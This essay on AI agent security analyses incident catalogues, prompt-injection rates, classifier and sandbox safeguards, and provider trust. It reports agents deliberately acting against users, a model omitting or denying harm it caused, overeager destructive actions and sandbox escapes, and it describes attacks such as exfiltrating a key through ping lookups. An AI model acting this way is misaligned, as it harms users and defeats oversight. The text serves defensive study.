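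The Ponemon Institute studied 602 breached organisations for IBM (2026), and more than 20% reported a breach of an AI model or application. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins and misconfigured cloud systems, at 27% each. These findings support the ordinary-security view more directly than either catalogue of agents does, though not every AI application is an agent.

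IBM also found that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. This doesn't show that such controls help, because the study included only breached organisations, and those without a breach may have lacked the controls just as often.

### Which incidents become public

Researchers have good reason to publish new ways to plant instructions. In Kumar and colleagues' full catalogue, 285 of the 487 records came from researchers' demonstrations or disclosures to vendors, and only five of these involved real harm. One website devoted to injection attacks supplied so many records that removing them raises the share involving real harm among the 336 comparable records from 24% to 31%. Injection therefore looks more common when demonstrations are counted than when only known losses are. Real thefts by injection may be undercounted, because a careful attacker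 leaves a log full of permitted actions and the victim may never report the theft.

Leaks of personal data often become public because the law requires the affected organization to notify somebody. Organizations usually don't have to report an agent that deletes a test server or sends a strange message. Verizon warns that differences in reporting rules can affect comparisons between industries, and they can also affect comparisons between causes. But catalogues of agent incidents can have the opposite bias. If a thief uses a stolen token without involving the agent, the theft would be prominent in a breach report but missing from a catalogue that only includes incidents in which the agent acted.

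AI companies decide how much to report about their own models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's safety reports, three from an OpenAI blog post, 18 from METR's own tests, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic may have published more detail than OpenAI, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept private. It also found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence, which is only mildly reassuring because an agent that succeeded would be the least likely to appear on the list.

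These sources record almost no misuse by providers, partly because customers can't see it and partly because the studies' rules exclude some of it. Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude failures of the vendor's own infrastructure, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues exclude harm that arises only from corporate data practices. Both exclusions make sense for studies of how agents behave, but the low count for providers is a result of the method and not evidence that providers are safe.

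Press reports also introduce errors. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected details in 76 of their 253 incidents and found two that primary sources contradicted. In one, headline writers blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

Sources sometimes disagree about the number of incidents. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* repeats a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's coding tools had caused at least two outages. Amazon acknowledges only one limited disruption, attributes it to "user error" rather than AI, and calls the claim of a second outage "entirely false". Many outlets repeated the original story, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. The editors of a database built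 from news coverage could therefore record one outage or two, and attribute the cause to the agent or the engineer, depending on which article they used.

Commercial interests affect all of this evidence, but not always in the same direction. Zenity, Cequence and IBM sell products for the problems their surveys describe. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security for agents, but they also warn readers not to use their catalogue to estimate risk or rank vendors, which makes the catalogue less useful as advertising.

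### Frequent losses and expensive ones

Even an unbiased count of incidents would not show a company what to defend against first, because some incidents do much more harm than others. Kumar and colleagues record each attack campaign once, however many victims it has. Under that rule, the theft of tokens from Drift, which may have affected more than 700 organisations, would count as much as the deletion of one person's photographs. Wang, Alam and colleagues' catalogue includes both an assistant that deleted more than 200 emails and an agent that sent away cryptocurrency worth about $441,000.

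In IBM's figures, compromised interfaces and misconfigured cloud systems were the most common causes of AI-related breaches, but the most expensive incidents involved prompt injection and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct private data. A defender would start with the first pair to reduce the number of incidents, but might start with the second to avoid a ruinous loss. Working out which pair did more damage in total would require the number and cost of incidents of each type, which the two rankings don't include.

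Suppose the software company in the running example loses $2,000 each time its agent makes a careless change, and this happens 50 times a year, for an annual cost of $100,000. Suppose also that an injector has a one in ten chance each year of stealing the price list, which would cost the company $3 million. The expected cost of theft is $300,000 a year, three times as much. But the chance of three years without a theft is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so after three years the company's records would probably contain 150 careless changes and no thefts. A manager who relied on those records would protect against the smaller danger.

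This doesn't justify assuming that any rare event is the greater threat. The result depends on the one-in-ten and $3 million figures, and a defender who can't support such figures could use the same argument to put any party first. Incident records can still help by showing whether an expensive event has happened to someone else and what it cost.

### A record that would help

A better incident record would describe each link in the causal chain separately instead of naming one main cause. For each link, it would state whether the harm would still have happened without it. It would also include a count of exposures, the occasions on which something could have gone wrong, and this count would have to be different for each party.

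| Party or fault | What to record about the incident | Exposures to count |
|---|---|---|
| Injector | Whether planted text reached the model, and how | Outside documents and messages the agent read |
| Model | Which harmful step it chose, and what the user had authorised | Tasks the agent attempted |
| Ordinary fault or excessive permissions | Which access was open, and whether the task needed it | Days on which that access was open |
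| Model provider | Who at the provider obtained or changed the data | Requests sent, and days the provider kept them |

Experiments support recording more than one cause for an incident. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt incidents in isolated test environments and ran current models in them. They took 208 sessions that ended in harm, returned to the first harmful step in each, and let the model choose again after one change, such as a warning about the hazard or a task without time pressure. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the rate of harm by half or more. In 62 of those 118, two or more changes each did so. A record with a single cause would have been incomplete for those 62, which are more than half of the sessions they could explain.

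Investigators should also rely on logs and the state of the affected systems, not the agent's own account. In the same experiments, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

Reports also seldom give the model's version, its standing instructions or the tool output it read just before the harmful action. Wang, Xiao and colleagues add that the two databases they used don't record how independently the agent was working, whether it had to stop for approval, whether anyone could undo the result, or who suffered the harm. With these details, a company could tell whether an incident elsewhere would be likely under its own settings.

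A company can apply someone else's incident record to its own situation if the record also counts how many tasks the agent ran and how many planted instructions it encountered. For example, a record might show 12 harmful overeager actions in 60,000 tasks and three successful injections among 300 planted instructions. The model caused four times as many incidents as attackers did, but the rates are one in 5,000 tasks and one in 100 planted instructions. At those rates, a company that runs the same number of tasks but receives 2,000 planted instructions, perhaps because its agent reads email from the public, should expect about 20 successful injections and 12 overeager actions.

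Some researchers already measure parts of this. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses a language model to check each transcript for overstated claims about how complete or well tested the work is, and for behaviour that weakens oversight of that work. This gives a rate per transcript, but only for the model's conduct. Wang, Alam and colleagues can compare causes, because they control how often a model meets each hazard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 sessions with planted instructions, but in 26% of the sessions without an attacker. These rates suggest that the model handles known injections better than ordinary hazards. They don't measure how often a real company would meet either, and the attacks were rebuilt from public ones rather than newly designed for that model.

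A company could collect most of these counts from its own logs, but it can't complete the provider's row, because only the provider knows which employees read a stored prompt or whether anyone altered a reply. Until providers give auditors or regulators access to records of those actions, investigators can use incident counts to compare three of the explanations for the missing price list, but the fourth, that the provider was responsible, will remain largely unmeasured.

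## Whether one safeguard can work whichever party is at fault

If one safeguard stopped harmful actions whatever their cause, a company could protect its price list without first working out who was most likely to take it. Anthropic argued twice in spring 2026 that a safeguard can work this way. Its March post on Claude Code's auto mode gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. "In all four cases, the defense is to block the action," Anthropic writes. Its May post on containment divides the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Anthropic argues that credentials that never enter a sandbox can't be stolen from it, whether by a user, a model that finds an unexpected path, or an attacker.

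| Possible cause | Auto mode list | Containment list |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or malicious user | Absent | User misuse |
| Honest mistake by the model | Listed | Model misbehaviour |
| Overeager action | Listed | Model misbehaviour |
| Misaligned model | Listed | Model misbehaviour |
| Prompt injection | Listed | External attackers |
| Conventional attack on the agent's software | Absent | External attackers |
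| Model provider | Absent | Absent |

Auto mode compares each action with what the user authorised, so it offers little protection against a user who authorises something harmful. Containment can also protect against such a user, because a blocked network connection stays blocked whoever asks for it. Neither list includes the model provider, which for these products is usually Anthropic itself.

### What auto mode catches

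Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. Searches and other actions that can't change anything skip the check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which is a second language model. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reconsiders anything the first flagged, reasoning in writing.

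The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read. Suppose the agent reads a web page with instructions to send a file of passwords to an outside address. The classifier can still catch the upload because the user didn't request it. Its input would be the same if the agent had proposed the upload unprompted, so the check can work without identifying the cause.

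Anthropic published these results in March:

| Test | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions.

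The 17% miss rate means about nine misses in 52 actions, so even if the 52 were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample is not random and leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

The thefts have a different weakness because Anthropic generated them for the test, with examples such as uploads of sensitive files and credentials hidden in web addresses. The 5.7% therefore measures how often the classifier misses a theft that the agent is already attempting. A prompt injection test also measures whether planted text can get the agent to attempt a theft, so the 5.7% doesn't conflict with the 720 failed injections in the Trajectory Labs test.

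Anthropic tuned the classifier to overeager actions and honest mistakes because the company had recorded specific examples of these but none of a misaligned model. The classifier still missed overeager actions more often than thefts. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated weak evidence as enough to show the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Uploading passwords to a stranger's server is probably easier to judge, since few ordinary requests could be mistaken for permission to do it.

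OpenAI's equivalent check showed the same pattern only when the test left out some kinds of injection. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When they included injections that deleted or tampered with data, the rate for injections fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the check allowed most of the missed cases because the actions weren't serious enough to block. The kind of action may therefore matter more to such a check than who or what caused it.

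Trębacz and colleagues also warn against treating their check as protection from a scheming model, which conflicts less than it seems to with Anthropic's claim about all four causes. Blocking a dangerous action works against a misaligned model if the check detects the danger, but a model that hides its intent could choose actions that look harmless. Anthropic accepts this and suggests monitoring the model's reasoning to catch such cases. The model could also act inside the sandbox, which OpenAI's check doesn't cover.

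Miss rates also depend on the work the agent is doing. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent made the change by editing project files. Among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the deliberately ambiguous tasks, and don't consider the two results contradictory.

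In August, Anthropic reported that a later version of auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in 1,053 test sessions. Changes to the classifier cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% against attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic.

### Adding up the expected losses

A simple model makes it easier to see when a defender can ignore the cause:

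Expected loss = the sum, over all causes, of attempts × miss rate × damage

Attempts are the harmful actions an agent tries to take in a year, the miss rate is the share of attempts the safeguards let through, and damage is the average harm per successful attempt. A classifier reduces the miss rate, while containment mainly reduces damage by limiting what a successful action can reach. Anthropic puts most of its effort into containment because better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but agents' wider access has increased the damage one failure could do.

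Suppose the software company's agent attempts 100 overeager actions and 50 data thefts a year, each success costs $10,000, and Anthropic's March miss rates apply. The company then lets the agent read email from the public, and attempted thefts rise to 400 a year.

| | Attempts | Miss rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions, before and after | 100 | 17% | $170,000 |
| Thefts before the agent reads public email | 50 | 5.7% | $28,500 |
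| Thefts after the agent reads public email | 400 | 5.7% | $228,000 |

At first, overeager actions did the company about six times as much damage as thefts. After the change, thefts did more, although the classifier was no worse at catching them. The classifier misses 17% of overeager actions and 5.7% of attempted thefts, so if each miss does equal damage, thefts become the larger problem once there are about three attempts for every overeager action.

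The change also affects which improvement is worth buying. Halving the miss rate for overeager actions saves $85,000 both before and after the agent starts reading public email. Halving it for thefts saves only $14,250 before, but $114,000 after. A company that can afford only one of these improvements needs to know the mix of attempts to choose between them, but it can rarely learn this from incident records.

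Containment is less sensitive to the mix of causes. If tighter limits cut the damage per success from $10,000 to $2,000, the expected loss falls by 80% both before and after the mix changes. This is the best argument that defenders don't have to choose which party to defend against, because it holds even if the company has badly misjudged which cause is more common.

But a single limit seldom reduces all damage equally. Egress control might prevent 90% of the damage from thefts but only 10% of the damage from overeager actions, many of which delete or change things inside the company. At those rates, it would save $42,650 before the agent reads public email, about half as much as the better check on overeager actions, and $222,200 afterwards, nearly twice as much as the best improvement to the classifier. The claim therefore works better for a combination of limits than for any one of them,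 and a company that can only build one at a time still has to decide which to build first.

The model also uses a fixed miss rate, which is reasonable for accidents but not for an attacker who can repeat whatever works. Willison (2026) describes an attack on auto mode that security researcher Johann Rehberger discovered and says works 80% of the time. At that rate, 50 attempted thefts would cost $400,000 a year instead of $28,500. In a few runs of the attack, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked its command.

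### Enforcement outside the model

Many systems-security researchers would not let a language model make the final decision about an agent's actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives that decision to a reference monitor, a program that checks each action against a written policy, whatever led the agent to request it. The paper argues against using another language model as the monitor, because nobody can specify exactly what the model will allow or prove that it will apply a policy consistently.

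Fixed rules are also easier to improve safely. If a developer removes an address from the approved list and changes nothing else, the agent can reach fewer places. But improving a classifier can make it worse at something it used to do well. After the changes prompted by Apollo Research, auto mode caught about half of the attacks in a fresh set that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

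Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested how well such limits work. They assumed that an attacker could make the model do anything, and tried up to 16 attacks on each of four open-source personal agents. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, failed against all 16. IronClaw, whose developers prioritized security, failed against only seven, partly because it lacked some of the features that the other attacks exploited.

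Attempts to collect stored credentials succeeded only against OpenClaw. Pirch and colleagues conclude that a correctly built sandbox can block every attack it is meant to stop, but that small mistakes are enough to defeat it. One such mistake let them change IronClaw's configuration. None of the four agents stopped one user from extracting another's data or an attacker from sending unauthorised messages.

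Most of the attacks on IronClaw still worked when the researchers tried two other models, which suggests that the agent's design mattered more than the model. The attackers were outsiders and malicious add-ons, so the tests are only indirect evidence about a misaligned model. But if the agent has no way to open a credential store, neither an attacker nor a misaligned model can make it do so.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) test this more directly in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. They gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, with no attacker involved. Simple measures reduced this by up to 96%. One measure they discuss, telling the model the sandbox's rules, should help with an overeager model but might not restrain one that intended to break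 the rules, in which case someone would have to repair the sandbox.

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine fixed limits with a classifier. Anthropic recommends containing the agent first and then influencing the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar arrangement, in which the company keeps its coding agent in a sandbox, restricts the addresses it can reach, and uses the automated check for riskier actions. If either the network rule or the classifier misses an upload of stolen data, the other may still catch it.

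### Rules that somebody has to write

Anthropic's argument about credentials depends on keeping them out of the sandbox, and its products differ in whether they do this. Claude Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's protected store and gives the agent a separate token with limited rights for each session. But by default, sandboxed shell commands in Claude Code can read most of the machine, including the files where developers commonly keep cloud credentials, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. They also inherit any secrets in Claude Code's own environment. The list of approved network addresses starts empty, so a command can't easily send these secrets out, but a developer who wants to keep them from the agent has to add a rule to do so.

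A rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a file may not be enough, because Claude Code's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules and may still be able to open it. Security researchers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every route to a protected resource pass through a check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case where Claude Code failed to meet this requirement. The program asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable, without asking. An attacker who injected instructions could have the agent put a stolen key into the address that `ping` looked up, and the lookup would deliver the key to the attacker's server.

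Even complete mediation enforces only the policy somebody wrote. A person can tell an agent not to share sensitive data, but a program must be told which files are sensitive and who may receive them. Both may change during a task, as when a developer asks for a private draft and then decides to publish it. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to turn such instructions into exact rules. A company can still write simple rules that hold for every task, such as one that keeps the coding agent away from payroll.

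Strictly containing an agent can also make an ordinary intrusion harder for a company's security team to notice. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and the software that companies use to detect intruders on their computers can't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but says this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Access the agent needs

An agent that can't reach anything valuable is safe but not very useful. The software consultancy Scott Logic points out that a well-isolated coding agent still needs outside services, such as the one that stores the source code, and often needs to change things there. A company can soon end up giving the agent most of the developer's privileges.

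An action that the user requested can also cause harm. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had asked for. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. Neither case involved an injector or an overeager agent. The nearest match on Anthropic's lists is user misuse, which includes running a destructive command without understanding it.

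CAPER, the paper's proposed system, tries a command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. It blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each task. Because CAPER examines effects, it can work without identifying whether the user, the agent or an attacker was responsible. It works better for commands that change local files than for those that send messages to other people, since a sandbox can show that an email would be sent but not what the recipient would do with it.

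### The party missing from both lists

Fixed limits offer some protection against the model provider. A dishonest or compromised provider could add its own tool requests to the model's replies, a danger Scott Logic also describes. A sandbox on the developer's machine would restrict those requests like any others. Auto mode's classifier would be a poor defence here because Anthropic runs both the classifier and the model it checks, so a provider that could alter the model's replies could probably alter the classifier's verdicts too.

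The same danger applies to a router, a service that passes an agent's requests on to one or more providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router holds the full text of every request and reply while it handles them. The agent can't tell whether the router has returned the provider's exact reply. A company that adds a router to make switching providers easier must therefore trust one more party.

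Limiting what the agent can read also keeps data from a hosted provider, which never receives a file the agent can't open. The coding agent doesn't need the company's cloud key to repair a failing test. If the company removes the key from the agent's environment, an attacker who injects instructions can't make the agent reveal it, an overeager agent can't use it, the provider can't receive it through the agent, and a thief who breaks into that environment won't find it.

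The company can't withhold next year's price list from an agent that has to reformat it, and if the model is hosted, its provider has to receive the prices too. Egress control would still hinder an attacker who injects instructions, and narrow permissions would limit an overeager agent. But if the company also distrusts the provider, it has to run the model itself, use confidential computing or give the job to a person.

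## What happens when a safeguard assumes the wrong party

A company that runs its own model keeps next year's price list from model providers, but the model it can afford to run may be easier for an attacker to fool with injected instructions. Other safeguards involve similar tradeoffs. In the ratings below, "harmful" means that a safeguard gives a party an advantage or makes problems harder to notice, even if it also does some good.

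| Safeguard | Model provider | Injector | The model itself | Leaks and loose permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Partial: the provider stores less but still reads every request | Harmful: the provider has less history in which to spot an attack | Harmful: the provider has less history in which to spot misbehaviour | Partial: text that nobody stores can't leak later |
| Self-hosted model | Strong on confidentiality: prompts stay inside the company | Harmful if the model obeys planted text more readily | None: a private model can misbehave too | Partial: fewer outside copies, but another server to secure |
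| Approval prompts | None: the provider has already received the text | Partial: users approve nearly everything | Partial: users pay less attention as a session goes on | None: a thief with a stolen key never sees a prompt |
| Automated check on actions | None: the provider often runs the check | Partial: it stops most attempted thefts | Partial: it stops most overeager actions | None: a thief who bypasses the agent bypasses the check |
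| Sandbox with egress control | Partial: it restricts commands but not what the provider reads | Strong: data can leave only through approved addresses | Partial: the agent can still damage files inside | Partial: it confines only malware that runs inside it |
| Sealed virtual machine | Partial: it confines any command the provider adds | Strong: credentials stay out of reach | Strong: damage stays within the shared folder | Harmful: security software can't see an intrusion inside it |
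| Narrow permissions | Partial: the provider never receives files the agent can't open | Partial: a thief gets only what the task needs | Partial: mistakes reach only what the task needs | Strong: a stolen key opens very little |
| Audit of software packages | None: it doesn't cover the hosted service | None: it checks code, not text | None: it doesn't limit what the agent does | Partial: it catches some malicious packages |

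These ratings apply only if the safeguards are set up correctly. Egress control, for example, is no longer strong once someone approves an address where strangers can receive files.

### When the attacker works through the user

A check on whether an action matches the user's wishes assumes that those wishes are the user's own. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the wishes were the attacker's, and Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

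Auto mode's classifier relies on the same assumption. It ignores web pages and files so that text planted in them can't affect its decisions, but an attack like the one in the exercise would put the attacker's text in the user's message, which the classifier checks for permission.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, which had already fooled one employee. They show how reliably Claude followed that prompt, but not how many employees would have pasted it or how often a different prompt would have worked.

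By August, Anthropic had stopped deferring to the user in one area. Auto mode now has "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve, which include sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule targets the kind of theft in the exercise, but it also blocks some honest requests. The classifier still has to detect the theft, and an attacker could also ask the employee in a phishing email to switch auto mode off.

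After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the message could act as a prompt injection. Staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Approval prompts and inattentive users

Approval prompts protect against the model only if users read them. Claude Code users approved 97% of requests in figures from August 2026, up from 93% earlier. This alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests.

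For a better test, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

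| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Having a person check as well would have stopped only six more commands, raising the total to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past auto mode were also harder for people to catch.

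Attention also declined over time. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic used this study to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, so a developer with a real database at stake might be more careful. But people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual. Even if real developers refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still refuse fewer than half.

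Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. People may be better at judging whether a plan is what they want than whether a shell command is safe, though they probably reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Frequent permission prompts also encourage people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Without a sandbox, users of these sessions have very little protection from a hijacked or overeager agent. A safeguard that needs constant attention can therefore leave people worse off than a less thorough one they would have kept on.

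The right amount of human review depends on who the user is and how often the agent asks. Anthropic did not rely on command approvals for Claude Cowork because an office worker can't be expected to judge shell commands. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. A developer can probably review one such change more carefully than the hundredth routine request of the day.

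### A private model that is easier to hijack

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, evaluated three DeepSeek models. Agents based on the most secure of them, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. The announcement also had a political purpose, and quoted the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

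Newer results are less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on it, and none succeeded. An automated attacker that adapted to each model needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed US models. This second test used only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

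CAISI tested the US models with their providers' extra safeguards on and the open-weight models without any, because a company that hosts its own model would get none by default. The comparison is fair to a buyer, but some of the gap may come from the open-weight models' lack of filters, which the company could add itself.

Many hosted models are vulnerable too. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The open-weight models were generally less robust, but attacks succeeded most often against Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). A model's family and training seemed to matter more than its general ability.

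An attacker can also reuse an attack on a different model. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 on other models, and they worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the target. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who finds a way to hijack a strong hosted model therefore has a good chance of hijacking a company's weaker private one.

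The size of the private model also matters. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on writing compliance documents, not on acting as agents. Three small open-weight models followed injected instructions between 84% and 90% of the time, compared with 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Small models are also the cheapest for a company to run.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found an exception in simulated legal work, where attackers hijacked an open-weight model, OSS-120B, in 30.9% of cases, compared with about 66% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The open-weight model did better because its context held less text, so it missed some of the planted instructions. A company could hardly rely on this as a defence, since the same limit could make the model miss part of a contract.

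Suppose the software company's private model follows planted instructions 12 times as often as its hosted one. To keep the expected loss from injection the same as with the hosted model, the company would have to prevent about 92% of the attempts or of the damage they do. That may be easy when the job is reformatting the internal price list, because the agent doesn't need web pages or outside email. The company could give this job to the private model without access to outside content, and use the hosted model for jobs that need that access.

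### Filters and audits for a different attacker

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well a filter made for chatbots protects an agent. They gave 19 models realistic computing tasks and planted instructions in files, terminal output and other places the models would come across. Attacks succeeded between 3.2% and 41.9% of the time, depending on the model.

Even with added classifiers designed to keep chats safe, attacks still worked about 44% of the time on a set of cases in which they often succeeded. This is not surprising, because a chatbot's filter mainly deals with users who ask for forbidden things. An instruction to upload a key file, written as a comment in a training script, contains nothing offensive and may look like an ordinary step. Stronger warnings in the model's own instructions worked better, cutting the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although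 the loss of usefulness varied from model to model.

Audits of outside software similarly miss some attacks. A careful company pins each package to a specific version, verifies its signature and reviews its source code, which helps against malicious packages. But Anthropic points out that an outside tool also brings text into the agent's context. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and then load a README with planted instructions. If the tool runs on someone else's server, its owner can also change how it behaves after the company has approved it.

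### Records that one defender deletes and another needs

A defender who distrusts the provider wants it to store as little text as possible, but people looking for an attack or a misbehaving agent need that text as evidence. Anthropic adopted its 30-day retention rule for this reason. If an attacker emails the same prompt injection to 1,000 companies, each company may see only one odd request. A provider that had stored requests from many of them could search for the pattern later, but under zero data retention it has to notice the attack as it happens.

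Even standard log retention may be too short. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Medicare breach in its own records. If a customer's agent had done the same thing, the provider's logs, normally kept for 30 days, would probably have been deleted by then.

Privacy choices also limit what providers can learn about their safeguards. When Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use, it looked only at accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. People who choose auto mode may do different work, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. The comparison also leaves out customers who refused to share their data, and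 some of them may be the ones a harmful action would hurt most.

As a compromise, Anthropic and OpenAI have schemes that keep the text in storage the customer controls, but the customer then has to protect the records. They contain whatever the agent has read, possibly including passwords, and DeepSeek's open database showed that badly protected logs can be exposed. A company that worries most about ordinary leaks might reasonably prefer to keep no logs, but then it would struggle to find out what its agent had done.

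Isolation can also hide evidence. In Claude Cowork, for example, a company's security software can't see into the virtual machine, so the virtual machine would confine any malware that got inside but also hide it from that software.

Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, which can help them reconstruct an incident but may not alert them in time to stop it. A live feed from inside the virtual machine would help, but it would also add a connection across the boundary, and in Anthropic's experience, custom components are the most likely to fail.

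### Worries without matching safeguards

In the AI Security Decisions Report, which Zeltser and Sounil Yu published in September 2026, over 300 security professionals described their defences. Their organisations most often relied on general-purpose tools they already owned, followed by features from AI and cloud providers, controls they had built themselves, and lastly products made specifically for AI security.

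Zeltser found that three parts of an agent were the least likely to have their own dedicated controls: the software that connects the model to its tools, the data the agent works from, and the credentials it uses. Respondents most often named the data and the credentials as their main worry. The result was nearly the reverse for code written by AI, which was the asset respondents most often reported having. Hardly anyone called it their main worry, and fewer than half of the organisations that had it gave it a dedicated control.

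A shortage of products doesn't seem to explain the gap. Zeltser also describes a catalogue of 239 AI security products, with 244 entries for the data an agent works from and 212 for the tools that connect it (one product can have several entries). But an entry records only what a product is supposed to cover, and the chat classifiers in the INFUSE tests show that a filter can check the right data for the wrong thing.

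General security tools can also be a reasonable choice. A company's existing login system may be able to give an agent narrow, short-lived credentials. But it won't detect a malicious instruction planted in a README, so a company that relies on it alone is better protected against people who steal credentials than against people who plant instructions.

The survey is a limited guide to the wider profession. In *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, Zeltser invited anyone whose job included securing AI to answer ten questions, so people particularly interested in the subject were probably more likely to take part. Zeltser also encourages readers to use the catalogue to fill the gaps the survey identifies.

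### A mistake or a decision

A company may lack a safeguard because it misjudged the threat or because it deliberately accepted the risk. If it accepted the risk, someone there can name the party it isn't defending against, describe what that party could do, and explain why preventing it isn't worthwhile. A company that misjudged the threat has overlooked the party or thinks a safeguard does something it doesn't.

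With Cowork, Anthropic was mistaken about what its list of approved addresses would stop, as the file theft showed. But it knowingly accepted some loss of security when it moved the program that runs the agent out of the virtual machine. In the original design, Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed at startup. Anthropic judged that the loss of security would be small, because code written by the agent would still run inside the virtual machine. That judgement could turn out to be wrong.

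The same setting can be a sensible choice for one developer and a mistake for another. A developer who turns off approval prompts in a disposable container with no credentials or network access has little to lose. One who does so on a laptop that holds the company's cloud key puts that key at risk, perhaps only because they were tired of clicking through the prompts.

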